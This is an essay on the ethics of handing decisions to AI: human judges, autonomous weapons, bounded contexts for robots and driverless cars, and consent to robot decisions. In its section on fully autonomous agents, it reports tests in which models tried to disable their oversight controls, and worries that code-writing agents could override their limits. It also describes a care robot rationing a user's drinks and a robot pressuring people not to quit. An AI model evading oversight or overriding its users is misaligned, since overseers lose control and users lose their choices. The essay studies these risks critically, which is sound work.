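Huq suspects that the demand for a person may be "little more than an aesthetic preference", and that what seems dehumanising today will seem ordinary to our children. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat mentions some research that found people see human judges as fairer than AI judges. Huq could accept this finding, since a widespread preference can still fade. But even if our children stop minding, something may still have been lost, because people can get used to bad treatment.

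Huq tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human one. At a minimum, the system making the decision must meet common industry standards and not rely on flawed data. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his position as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that this right has failed both to secure accuracy and to protect dignity. But he wants the law to foster human agency, and thinks it can no longer do so just by putting a person in the loop.

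In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) criticise arguments that start from how badly people make decisions. They think that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This exposes a gap in Huq's proposal, because a system could predict perfectly who will reoffend without helping a judge decide how much punishment anyone deserves.

### A judge who could stand in the dock

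In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) offer a different defence of human judges, based on equality among citizens. They expected the argument that people catch errors machines miss to weaken as technology improved, and looked for a stronger one. They proposed that in a democracy, whoever makes a decision should also be liable to suffer one like it. A juror who convicts a neighbour today could be the defendant next year, and she judges with that in mind. Since a machine never faces trial, they conclude, half in jest, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

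The idea goes back to Aristotle. *Aristotle and AI* (2024) takes from him the ideal of free and equal citizens "ruling and being ruled in turn", and argues that taking part in government has a value that does not depend on getting the best result. Jurors drawn from the general public fit this ideal well, but professional judges fit it less well. A wealthy judge could legally be tried for stealing groceries, but she is very unlikely ever to need to steal them. If legal liability is enough to make the roles of judge and defendant reversible, the requirement is rather weak. If judges must have a real chance of becoming defendants, many human judges fail the requirement too.

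In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) objects that role reversal serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. One such end might be to stop judges from imposing burdens they will never bear themselves. An AI judge has no comforts of its own to protect, and the legislators who approve its rules could be subject to them like everybody else. Role reversal might then be essential only when the judges are human.

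In a later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) name mercy as an end that they think a machine could not serve even in principle. Tasioulas had explained why mercy might need a person. A judge can often choose from a range of sentences, none of which is uniquely correct. When she picks a lenient one in response to an offender's plea, she gives him a gift, perhaps in the hope that he has repented. Programmers could make a machine lenient towards one offender in twenty, or towards all who show remorse, but that leniency would come from a lottery or a rule and would not be a gift from anyone.

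Huq answers that mercy is a poor foundation for a right because nobody is entitled to it. This answer is too quick, because a prisoner with no right to a pardon may still have a right to ask for one from someone who is able to grant it, and the flawless machine takes away that chance.

A better objection is that the discretion judges need to show mercy also lets them be harsh, so a defendant's sentence depends partly on which judge hears the case. In 2005, the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines no longer bound judges. Huq reports that differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and that some studies also found wider racial disparities. Tasioulas acknowledges that discretion can conflict with treating like cases alike, and doesn't think that either must always take priority.

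### Choices with no best option

Tasioulas's point that several sentencing options may be eligible and none of them best also applies to how people run their own lives. The philosopher Ruth Chang has developed this idea into a theory of hard choices. Kozlovski (2023) uses her theory in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* to decide what people should not leave to AI.

Suppose someone has to choose between working as a musician and working as an accountant. Music offers more artistic pleasure and accounting more security, and after much thought neither seems better overall. The jobs are not equally good either, because if they were, a small improvement to one would make it the better choice. Adding $500 a year to the accountant's salary still doesn't make accounting seem better than music. Chang says that the jobs are "on a par", a fourth possibility besides better, worse and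 equal.

When options are on a par, more research won't find the right answer, because there isn't one. On Chang's view, the chooser has to commit herself. She becomes someone who puts art before security, and this commitment gives her a reason to choose music that she did not have before. Kozlovski points out that it would be easy to write an algorithm that picked one of the jobs. But if the chooser let it decide, she would give up some of her power to shape who she is.

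The salary test does not quite prove that parity exists, because one career may be better for her even if she can't tell which. Someone who can't tell which of two large jars holds more coins still won't know after a friend adds one coin to the left jar, though one jar may well hold more. Chang's defenders have to show that hard choices involve more than ignorance. If hard choices are only a matter of ignorance, a well-informed machine could help a great deal.

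Even if there are hard choices, it is less clear that the person facing one has to select the option herself. A woman may go into accounting because her father insisted, and commit to it so fully that the life becomes hers. She could do the same with a career that a machine suggested. But nobody else can make that commitment for her, so a machine that proposes a career is much less of a threat to her than one that enrols her in the course.

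Chang's argument is also a better defense of people's choices about their own lives than of officials' choices about others. A patient should decide whether a longer life is worth a drug's side effects, and neither her doctor nor a machine should decide it for her. A judge who commits himself to being severe may be shaping his own life, but he is also imposing harsher sentences on other people.

The philosopher Arthur Kuflik gives a more everyday example of a decision that people should make themselves: choosing a gift for a friend. Part of what the giver offers is the effort of thinking about the friend, and that would be missing if a program chose the gift, even if it could use her browsing history to find something she would like better. The human choice is valuable to the person who receives the gift, so the example is closer to Susienka's defendant than to Chang's musician. That value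 depends on what the recipient wants. Couples who send out a wedding list are asking guests to buy from it instead of thinking of a gift themselves, and nobody is insulted.

### Decisions to kill

This question is most serious for weapons that select their own targets. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that such a weapon could not act for the right reasons even if it always hit the right targets. They compared it with a racist soldier who kills only legitimate targets in a just war, but does so out of hatred. Most of us would object to sending him even though he obeys the rules. The machine feels no hatred, but it also does not act out of respect for justice or human life. In a passage that Susienka quotes, they hold that moral judgment requires something like moral imagination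 or moral experience, which they think machines cannot have.

An obvious objection is that people under fire have more urgent concerns than their attackers' reasons. If autonomous weapons would kill half as many civilians as soldiers do, it is hard to justify the extra deaths to the victims' families by saying that they allowed someone to act from the right motive. Tasioulas allows that such benefits might outweigh the loss of the human decision. But the comparison has to cover whole wars, because a weapon that halves the deaths per strike still kills more people if commanders order three times as many strikes. Huq, who is otherwise very sceptical of the right to a human decision, notes that automation makes each use of force cheaper, and that keeping people involved might prevent a rapid growth in drone killings.

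Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that already restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Their expert group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Its mandate was to work out elements of an agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026, leaving open whether the agreement should be binding. Any new protocol would need months of ratifications to take effect, so no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force in early December 2026.

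Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. On October 30, 2026, he told a group of AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility.

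People who do not accept the pope's authority can still weigh his concern about responsibility, which Susienka and Tasioulas share. His demand for oversight is weaker than their demand in one respect, because officers who watch over a weapon and can call it off are exercising oversight even if none of them decided to kill the particular man it targets.

### The defendant who would rather have the machine

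In a hypothetical district, human judges convict 4 of every 100 innocent defendants, and a machine would convict 1. An innocent woman awaiting trial there belongs to a minority that the local courts have treated badly for decades, and she asks the court to let the machine decide her case.

If the right to a human decision exists for the defendant's benefit, she should be able to waive it, much as American defendants can often waive a jury. Susienka would not stop people from having AI judges if they want them, although she thinks that wish should make the rest of us ask how the courts lost their trust. But parts of Susienka's argument concern other people's interests, which do not seem to be the defendant's to waive. The second harm she describes is that the judge and other citizens lose practice in taking responsibility. Role reversal is also an ideal for the whole community. And the victim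 of the crime may want a person to hear the case, whatever the defendant prefers.

These interests are real but too weak to justify refusing her. Making her run four times the risk of a wrongful conviction so that her neighbours can keep practising moral judgment would use her as a means to their improvement, which is hard to reconcile with respect for human dignity. The victim's interest in a correct verdict is also a reason to use the machine. If citizens need practice in judging, they can get it by trying defendants who want a human court.

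The waiver of a human judge has to be a free choice. If the machine can hear a defendant's case tomorrow and the human court has a two-year queue, the delay pressures her to choose the machine. A widely used waiver could also hurt people who don't use it. If innocent defendants tended to pick the machine for its accuracy, asking for a human judge might begin to look like an admission of guilt, even when the defendant only wanted to ask for mercy.

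Huq reads European data-protection law as giving people a fairly general right to opt out of automated decisions. An opt-out makes the machine the default, so anyone who wants a person to decide has to ask, and people in trouble with the authorities are often afraid to. For decisions as serious as imprisonment, it would be safer to give defendants a human judge by default and let them waive that right if they prefer the machine.

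### The referee with five minutes

All of this assumes the human decision-maker pays attention. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have generative AI draft rulings on contested unemployment benefits. The aim is to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The tool reads the hearing transcript and the documents, and recommends that the state approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee reviews the recommendation and, if they agree, signs and issues the decision. If they disagree, they have to revise the document, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy.

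Formally, a person decides every claim. The arrangement also passes the role-reversal test, because a referee can lose his job and claim benefits like anyone else. But the easiest thing for a referee to do is sign, and one who used to need three hours can hardly make a judgment his own in five minutes, so by Susienka's standard the claimant has not received what she is owed.

She would not receive it from a hurried referee without a computer either. Susienka is therefore defending a right to another person's attention, which employing human beings does not guarantee. If the only real alternative to the machine is a tired official who skims the file, replacing him loses little of what she values, and the more accurate of the two should probably decide. Tasioulas makes a related point about robot tutors and doctors. He thinks it would be perverse to withhold them for the sake of an ideal human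 service that people are never likely to get.

Solove and Matsumi would rightly be suspicious if a state gave its referees too little time and then cited their carelessness as a reason to automate. But in Nevada, each five-minute ruling would free nearly three hours, almost enough for a referee to work through another claimant's file properly. The state could use those hours for the people who ask for them.

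## Limiting robots to bounded contexts

People can hand many decisions to a machine without wronging anyone, but a machine that decides well in one place may decide badly in another. A robot that safely brings someone their evening pill in one flat could fail next door, where the drawer sticks and a dog sleeps in the hall. One response is to limit what the robot can decide, and where and when it can do so.

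A bounded context is a set of tasks and conditions, stated in advance, and the robot may make decisions only within it. A brochure that lists what a robot does well doesn't create a bounded context, because it sets no limits. A manufacturer can't create one after an accident by announcing that the robot was unsuitable for kitchens.

People can draw the boundary in at least five ways. For the care robot, they might look like this:

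- By task: the robot may bring a tablet but may not choose the drug.
- By physical environment: it may work in this flat, on one floor, with the lights on.
- By stakes: it may handle vitamins but not blood thinners.
- By reversibility: it may put a tablet on the table, where someone can take it away again, but not in the patient's mouth.
- By time: it may open the drawer only around eight in the evening, and its permission lapses after three months unless someone renews it.

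A decision's stakes often don't match how hard it is to reverse. Wrongly freezing someone's bank account may do serious harm even though the bank can unfreeze it, while a robot that throws away an old photograph may do only minor but permanent harm. Reversibility also depends on someone noticing the mistake in time. For example, a nurse can take back the wrong tablet only before the patient swallows it.

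### The permitted conditions of a driverless car

Engineers call the bounded context of a driverless car its operational design domain, the conditions in which its designers intend it to drive itself. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' list *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) gives examples. Mercedes-Benz's cars could drive themselves on freeways and highways in four metropolitan areas, on Interstate 5, and on Interstate 15 between the Los Angeles area and Nevada. They could do this only in the daytime, at up to 40 miles per hour, and not in snowstorms, on flooded highways, or in heavy fog, smoke or dust. Waymo's cars could drive themselves at any hour and speed and in all rain and fog, but only in named counties and cities.

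Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026) reports that California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026, which also opened its roads to heavy driverless trucks. The text of the rules is the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*. Before the public can use an ordinary driverless car, its manufacturer must test it for at least 50,000 miles on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain", meaning the conditions in which it is designed to drive. Changing the permitted conditions later requires 25,000 test miles. Heavy trucks must complete 500,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one.

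The manufacturer must also certify that its design prevents the car from driving itself outside the domain. It must list the conditions that the car cannot handle and describe what the car will do if it meets them, such as handing control to a driver or moving out of traffic and stopping. Anyone who buys or leases such a car must first accept an agreement certifying that they understand its capabilities and restrictions.

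Regulators can expand or shrink the area where a robot may operate. In November 2025 the DMV extended Waymo's permitted area from the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and Los Angeles to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025). A year later it imposed the freeway ban, which Paoletto attributes to Waymo's cars repeatedly driving into construction zones (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Banning the cars only from construction zones would have done little, because they were already failing to stay out of them. Freeways are on the map, so a car can avoid them without having to recognise anything unusual.

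Since July 2026, the California rules have also let emergency officials set boundaries on the spot. If an official sends an electronic message marking off an area, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

### What a machine can do and what it ought to do

These conditions are nearly all technical. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) argue in *Meaningful human control* that a boundary should also cover what a machine ought to do. Meaningful human control, an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons, holds that people should remain in control of systems that combine people and machines, and so remain morally responsible for what those systems do.

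The proposal for a "moral operational design domain" uses a hammer as an example. Someone can hit a nail or another person with a hammer, but ought to hit only the nail. Everyone knows this, so nobody needs to write it down. The proper uses of a program that screens job applicants are much less obvious.

In one example, job applicants answer questions on video, and a program scores traits such as creativity from their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The program learned from current employees' interviews and performance reviews. A technical boundary might specify the language and the type of job. A moral boundary must account for the employer's wish to reduce discrimination and the applicants' interest in deciding how to present themselves, which may conflict.

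Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest methods such as interviews and workshops for finding out which moral considerations matter. To keep a machine inside the technical part of the boundary, they point to geofencing, which confines a vehicle to a mapped area, and to aircraft systems that block any pilot command that would take the plane beyond its safe limits. They offer no equally firm method for the moral part, and concede that its boundaries "will remain blurred" because moral considerations are hard to measure and people disagree about them. People therefore have to decide when the system should depart from its boundary, and whether using a machine is acceptable at all.

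This is a serious concession, since a machine cannot stay within limits that nobody can define. The moral domain seems more useful as something people write down before they install the machine. An employer who has to state in writing that the program will mark people down for their facial expressions may decide not to buy it.

### Fitting the world to the machine

Besides keeping a robot out of difficult places, people can make a place easier for it. In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, extended the word to the way people shape an environment around a machine's limited abilities. A dishwasher, for example, is a closed box arranged so that a simple machine can clean plates. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, on a later book by Floridi, notes that the result is indistinguishable from washing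 by hand, though the process is drastically different and needs no intelligence. Similarly, Floridi thought driverless vehicles were improving because their surroundings were becoming better suited to them.

Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, extended Floridi's account of when machines succeed to the question of when people should accept them. He argued that before relying on a machine, people should know its inputs, its possible outputs, its purpose, the limits of the situations it will face, and the data it learned from. They need not know how it reaches its decisions. A program that classifies photographs of moles as malignant or harmless can be acceptable even if nobody can explain its results. But its users need to know if it learned mostly from fair-skinned patients, because it will then do worse on darker skin.

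Strict limits on outputs can make up for loose limits on inputs. AlphaGo would stay harmless even if it received video from every security camera in the world, because it can only output Go moves. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner can check the floor first and pick up anything that might cause trouble, but a robot that guides a blind person around a city could encounter almost anything. Robbins had a similar worry about a robot that decides which hospital patients to treat first, since a mistake could kill someone.

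Robbins also thought it unethical to use driverless cars, because their envelope would be too difficult or costly to build. Waymo's record since then counts against this view, because its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers even though nobody can list everything the cars might meet. A long record on varied roads can partly replace a complete list of inputs. Robbins would probably not be persuaded, since he wrote that no calculation of benefits removes the disturbing thought that a car may hit someone for unknown reasons. But human drivers also hit people for reasons nobody could have listed beforehand. His demand is more convincing for new machines, which don't have a record yet.

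### The argument from tested competence

The main argument for bounding robots is about evidence:

1. Tests show a machine's competence only for the conditions they covered.
2. Nobody should give a machine more authority than its shown competence supports.
3. So a machine's authority should stop where its testing stopped.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues defend something close to the second premise. They hold that people and machines should have authority only over tasks they are able to perform, and that people should be responsible only for tasks they have authority over. The argument needs a stricter rule, that authority requires demonstrated ability. The stricter rule seems reasonable, since someone deciding whether to rely on a machine can't make use of an ability that nobody knows it has.

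The first premise has to mean conditions that are alike in the respects that matter. If it meant identical conditions, it would rule out every robot, because no two evenings are exactly the same. If the patient buys new curtains, nobody needs to retest the care robot unless its camera locates the drawer by its contrast with the old ones. To know which changes matter, people have to know something about the machine's inputs, as Robbins says.

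The amount of testing matters as well as its range. Waymo counts 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, or about 0.19 per 50,000 miles. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, a car as dangerous as those drivers has an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash. A car five times as dangerous still has a 39% chance. Testing over California's 50,000-mile minimum can therefore reveal conditions that a car handles badly, but it cannot show that serious crashes are rare. The state also asks for reports of collisions and certain braking events, and for a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe.

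A machine may still have to act when it reaches the limits of its authority. A self-driving car that runs into thick fog at sixty miles an hour has to do something. Pulling over is also a decision, and one that its makers may never have tested in fog.

The argument also assumes that someone better placed can take over. If a building has collapsed and no person can get in, it may be right to send in a rescue robot even though conditions there are unlike any it was tested in. Having a robot stop when it reaches untested conditions is a good default, but there should be an exception when waiting for a person would be worse.

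### Three objections to boundaries

Nobody can specify a boundary completely. Mercedes-Benz's list excludes "heavy" fog, for example, but someone has to decide what counts as heavy. Designers can reduce the problem by listing what the robot may do and forbidding everything else, so that an unlisted situation counts as outside the boundary. But this works only if the robot can recognize an unlisted situation. When the visiting nurse gives the patient her tablet at seven, the evening still looks ordinary to the care robot at eight. Some situations will also fall outside every boundary anyone thought to draw.

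Bounding a robot's context may also mean reshaping human spaces to suit machines. Floridi warned that technologies might "constrain us to adjust to them". According to Robbins, a full envelope, or bounded environment, for driverless cars would involve roads with signs that transmit signals and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. People who could not afford the new cars might have to drive on crumbling roads while the money went elsewhere. He wanted people to know what envelope a machine needs before it arrives, so that they could refuse.

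This objection is strong when the burden falls on people who gain nothing from the machine. A dishwasher takes up space in its owner's kitchen, whereas closing a road to cyclists is a loss to everyone who cycles. But the objection applies only to reshaping shared places, which people can avoid by keeping the machine out of them.

General-purpose models present a different problem, because their makers build them to work outside any fixed list of inputs. Robbins accepted that his requirements would exclude general AI by definition, but in 2019 he thought it was not on the horizon. *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* likewise placed it in the very remote future at best. Language models can now read a nurse's handwriting, discuss drug interactions and write software. Restricting one to a short list of inputs would remove much of the reason for using it.

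It may be better to restrict what the model can do. Robbins imagined a phone app that could use any data but could only advise its owner whether to wear a jacket. Similarly, the care robot's language model might read everything on the kitchen table, while a separate lock lets the drawer open only once a day, whatever the model writes. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent's autonomy, which is how far it operates without user involvement, from its agency, which depends on the range of its tools. A robot that can open only one drawer but does so unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency.

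The lock does not limit what the robot says, though. A robot that can talk could tell the patient to take two tablets from the box beside her bed.

### The 2025 case against fully autonomous agents

Software that can write its own programs may be able to get around limits on which tools it can use. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI agents into five levels by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three levels, the model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote, then which tools to run and how, and then whether to keep going. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

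At the four lower levels, developers control the code that the agent can use and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could override the limits that people have set and create unforeseen security breaches. Mitchell and colleagues examined how giving agents more control affects values such as safety, privacy and efficiency. They found that it could make agents more helpful, but also increased the risks to safety, security and privacy. They saw no clear benefit in full autonomy and preferred systems that leave people some control.

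They drew these conclusions from research, product descriptions and news reports, without measuring how often agents at each level cause harm. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people found the error by checking other warning systems. That is a good reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but those computers were not writing their own code, so it is little evidence about the top level in particular.

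The paper's main text defines a fully autonomous agent as one that writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", but its table of levels leaves those words out. The ban is much easier to defend with that qualification, because it then covers only agents that can leave any bounded context. Otherwise it would also cover ordinary programming assistants that run their code in a sealed test environment.

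*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion but defines full autonomy differently. It uses a three-level scale from 1990, on which a system achieves the objectives people set, adapts to changes in its environment, or develops its own objectives. A system is fully autonomous if it develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. A programming agent that could write any code, but only in pursuit of its user's goal, could therefore be fully autonomous under Mitchell and colleagues' definition but not under this one.

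Adewumi and colleagues give twelve arguments, including bias, job losses and security. Several apply equally to machines that only pursue the goals people give them, since a hiring program can be biased without aims of its own. They also cite a count of AI incidents in the media, which rose from under 100 to over 600 after February 2023. But AI use and press interest were probably growing too, and the count does not isolate autonomous systems. Their better evidence comes from tests in which leading models, strongly nudged to pursue a goal, tried to disable their oversight controls.

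They also answer the complaint that human oversight slows progress, arguing that removing people would make them redundant and leave them feeling less valuable. That is a weak answer if people die because of the delay. The tests are a stronger reason to accept some delay.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) responds to the call for a ban by separating autonomy from capability. Developers can run the same capable model with a user who directs each step, approves its actions, or only watches. On this view, developers choose the level of autonomy and should measure it separately from capability. People could therefore forbid full autonomy without giving up capable models, though this doesn't show that full autonomy is safe. But a ban works only if agents can't get around it, and Mitchell and colleagues fear that code-writing agents will.

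*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) raises a difficulty for the ban on machines that set their own objectives. An agent might have to adjust its priorities to settle a choice in which no option is best. Adjusting them within set limits requires less than full autonomy, but the paper concedes that the difference may be very small. It also suggests that people might keep some trade-offs for themselves even if machines could make them. This could be quite simple for a care robot, which would be allowed to decide whether to go round the table or wait for the patient to move her chair, but not whether she should put a longer life before a more comfortable one.

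### A written boundary for the care robot

Suppose that the patient, her daughter and a pharmacist agree on these terms:

1. The robot may take one tablet of the listed drug from the locked drawer and put it on the kitchen table. It may not handle other drugs or give advice about any drug.
2. It may do this once a day, in the patient's flat, between 7:45 and 8:15 in the evening.
3. The listed drug must be one that the pharmacist considers safe to miss for an evening.
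4. If any condition fails, the robot keeps the drawer locked and calls the daughter.
5. The permission ends after three months, or as soon as the prescription changes.

On the night when the nurse comes at seven, the robot can open the drawer at eight without breaking any of these terms. It has the right drug, flat and time, and has not yet brought a tablet that day. The family could add the condition they wanted all along, that the patient must not already have had her dose, but the robot has no way to check this.

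They could ask the nurse to record each dose on the robot's screen. That would be a small case of enveloping, with the nurse adjusting her work to suit the robot, and it would fail the first time a replacement nurse didn't know about the screen. Or they could choose a cruder condition that the robot can detect with a sensor on the front door, such as whether anyone has come in since noon. If someone has, the robot could keep the drawer locked and call the daughter.

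If visitors come on 100 afternoons a year and a nurse gives the dose on 2 of them, the door rule prevents 2 double doses and causes 98 unnecessary calls. The calls are worth making if a double dose would put the patient in hospital, but if the drug is a vitamin, the daughter will probably stop answering them.

Before relying on either arrangement, the family should check that the call goes through when the internet is down. They should also try the arrangement on evenings with visitors, because a month of quiet evenings would not show whether it works when people are visiting.

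The third term matters because locking the drawer is the robot's equivalent of pulling over. If the patient takes a drug for epilepsy, missing a dose could bring on a seizure, so locking the drawer is not a safe way to stop. The family should then use the robot for that drug only if someone nearby can bring the tablet whenever the robot does not.

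## Informed consent to a robot's decisions

Informed consent is voluntary permission from someone who is able to give it, understands what she is permitting and can withdraw it. The patient's agreement to the written terms for her care robot may not meet this standard. She may have signed because her daughter was in a hurry, or because she wrongly believed the robot would know whether she had already taken her tablet.

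The standard of informed consent comes from medicine. Well into the twentieth century, doctors commonly made even end-of-life decisions for their patients. *The Heart of the Matter*, by Burton, Clayville and colleagues, attributes the shift away from this practice partly to social movements seeking more power for individuals, and partly to doctors who wanted protection from malpractice claims. In the United States, a doctor must now explain a procedure's risks, benefits and alternatives before the patient signs a consent form. The signature records that conversation, and the patient can change her mind at any point before or during the procedure.

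### What valid consent requires

The person consenting must have the capacity to decide. Doctors presume that adults have it, but young children, sedated patients and people with dementia may not. Burton and colleagues add prisoners, who may not be free from coercion. Capacity can also come and go, and some robots act when a person cannot decide. A surgical robot, for example, operates on a patient under anaesthetic.

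Informed consent requires telling people what decisions a robot will make, as well as what jobs it will do. The philosopher Jason Millar gives an invented example in *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making in Robots* (2016). Mia, a 43-year-old alcoholic who lives alone, has broken her pelvis and an arm. Renting a care robot called C-bot lets her leave hospital much sooner. Within a week, C-bot calculates that she has drunk too much and, to her surprise, refuses to bring her another drink. Mia had agreed to have the robot fetch her drinks, but not to let it decide how many she could have.

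Millar thinks Mia should be able to set the limit herself, because a visiting nurse would advise her about drinking but would not ration her drinks. He would allow C-bot one safeguard, which is to set her a task about as hard as walking to the kitchen and refuse the drink if she could not manage it.

Nobody could give permission for every small decision. Millar points out that a patient in intensive care consents to a course of treatment, and the nurse then decides how to give the drugs without asking each time. If the course of treatment changes, someone has to ask the patient again. Consent to a robot's decisions can work the same way. The patient lets the robot make decisions within a defined context, and the robot needs no further permission while it stays within that context.

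People may not understand what they have been told. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who consents to a "tissue removal" and may not realise that the surgeon will take out a whole organ. A robot's body can also mislead people. If it closes its eyes, they will think it has stopped watching, even if it has cameras elsewhere. The patient needs to know what her robot can detect, but not how its software works. Her daughter could check that she understands by asking her what the robot will do if a nurse has already given her the tablet. If the patient answers that the robot will know, she has not understood.

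Consent must also be voluntary. Berzuk and colleagues worry about parents who need a robot for an autistic child and must either accept the company's terms or go without. A choice between hard options can still be voluntary, or no seriously ill person could consent to surgery. It matters more whether someone has made refusal worse than it ought to be. If a council owes people an evening visit from a carer and stops the visits for anyone who turns down the robot, it is pressuring them to accept.

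Finally, the person must be able to withdraw consent. A patient can tell a nurse to stop in any words she likes, but a robot may respond only to a certain phrase or a button on its back. Before anyone relies on her right to withdraw, someone should check that she can say the phrase or reach the button.

### The tunnel problem

Millar's best-known example, from Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), is about a decision a designer makes on a passenger's behalf. A driverless car is approaching a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child runs out and falls in front of the entrance. The car can carry on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill its passenger.

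Millar was less interested in what the car should do than in who should decide. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The dilemma has no correct answer that designers could find and build into every car.
2. For the passenger, it is in effect an end-of-life decision.
3. In medicine, such decisions generally belong to the person whose life is at stake. A cancer patient decides whether to have chemotherapy, and a doctor who decides for her is acting paternalistically.
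4. A designer who fixes the car's choice makes this decision for the passenger.
5. So the designer wrongs the passenger much as the paternalistic doctor wrongs the patient.

In a poll by the Open Roboethics initiative, 77% of participants said that engineers did not have the moral authority to decide, but participants split almost evenly over whether the car's user or lawmakers should decide. The poll therefore supports Millar's case against designers much better than his case for passengers. Millar did not rely heavily on the poll. He wrote that even if 99% of users wanted the car to hit the child, that would not give designers the authority to program it that way.

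One objection is that nobody can give informed consent in half a second. Practical Ethics, a blog at the University of Oxford, makes a similar point about override buttons, which a passenger may not have time to press. Millar answers that buyers could choose their car's ethics settings beforehand, much as patients write advance directives stating what care they want if they become unable to decide. He would ask buyers only about serious matters, because asking about every possible crash would make the cars impractical.

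This solves the problem of time, but the buyer has to imagine the situation from a showroom. She may also feel differently ten years later, so the car would need to ask again. A passenger in a driverless taxi did not buy the car, so the company would have to choose for her or ask before each ride whether she would rather die than hit a child.

A more serious flaw in the comparison with medicine is that a cancer patient decides what happens to her own body, whereas the passenger, in choosing the car's setting, also decides whether a child dies. A patient may not consent to a kidney donation on behalf of the person in the next bed. The passenger can agree to hit the wall, and Millar has a good case that designers should not choose that for her without asking. But if the car may drive on, it must be for some reason other than her consent.

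### When there is no time to ask

Robots will sometimes have to act on people who have not agreed to anything. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) uses the law on wrongs such as battery and trespass to distinguish several kinds of consent. Actual consent is a person's own willingness, which she may express in words or actions. For example, a diner who holds out his arms so the head waiter can take his coat has given actual consent.

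With apparent consent, a person is not willing, but someone else reasonably believes that she is. For example, a businessman may shake a woman's hand at the end of a meeting without knowing that she objects to being touched. With presumed consent, the other person knows that she has not agreed, but reasonably believes that she would if there were a chance to ask. A passer-by who pushes a child out of the way of traffic can rely on presumed consent, even if the push breaks the child's arm.

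Suppose a rescue robot crawls into a collapsed building and finds a man with a beam across his legs. If he reaches out to be pulled free, he has given actual consent. If he was only shielding his eyes from the robot's lamp, the consent is merely apparent, and it counts only if the robot's interpretation was reasonable. Whether it was reasonable depends on the robot's makers, who should have tested how often it confuses the two gestures. If the man is unconscious, the robot's operators can presume his consent, because almost anyone would risk a broken rib to be freed.

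If the injured man is awake and shouts at the robot to stop, his consent can no longer be presumed. He may know that the beam is holding up the ceiling over his wife. Sarathy and colleagues also describe constructive consent, which the law imposes despite a person's objections, as when a police officer makes a driver wait at the scene of an accident. But they call it controversial and confine it to minor acts, which rules out dragging an injured man across concrete.

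Presumed consent works best when nearly everyone would give the same answer, so it cannot settle the tunnel problem. In the Open Roboethics poll, nearly 40% of participants said they would rather sacrifice themselves than kill the child. A designer who presumed either answer would be wrong about many passengers.

### Robots that trigger social instincts

Mia's hospital could have solved her problem by telling her about the drinking limit. Berzuk and colleagues argue that information is not enough with social robots, which engineers design to smile, hesitate and hold someone's gaze as a living thing would. This behaviour triggers social responses that may be rooted in biology and can occur even when people know they are dealing with a machine. A user might therefore know all the relevant facts and still make a decision that is not really her own.

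In one experiment, participants did menial tasks and knew they could quit at any time. Whenever someone tried to quit, a robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed. Many of them believed that the robot was broken or mistaken. In another study, people helped a robot for nearly 30% longer when it adapted its script to their cultural background.

These results are good evidence that robots can put pressure on people, but weaker evidence that information cannot help. People can know that they may leave without knowing that a robot will try to talk them out of it, and a specific warning might have worked better. People also give in to other people. A patient may agree to an operation partly because she likes the surgeon, and we do not usually think this invalidates her consent.

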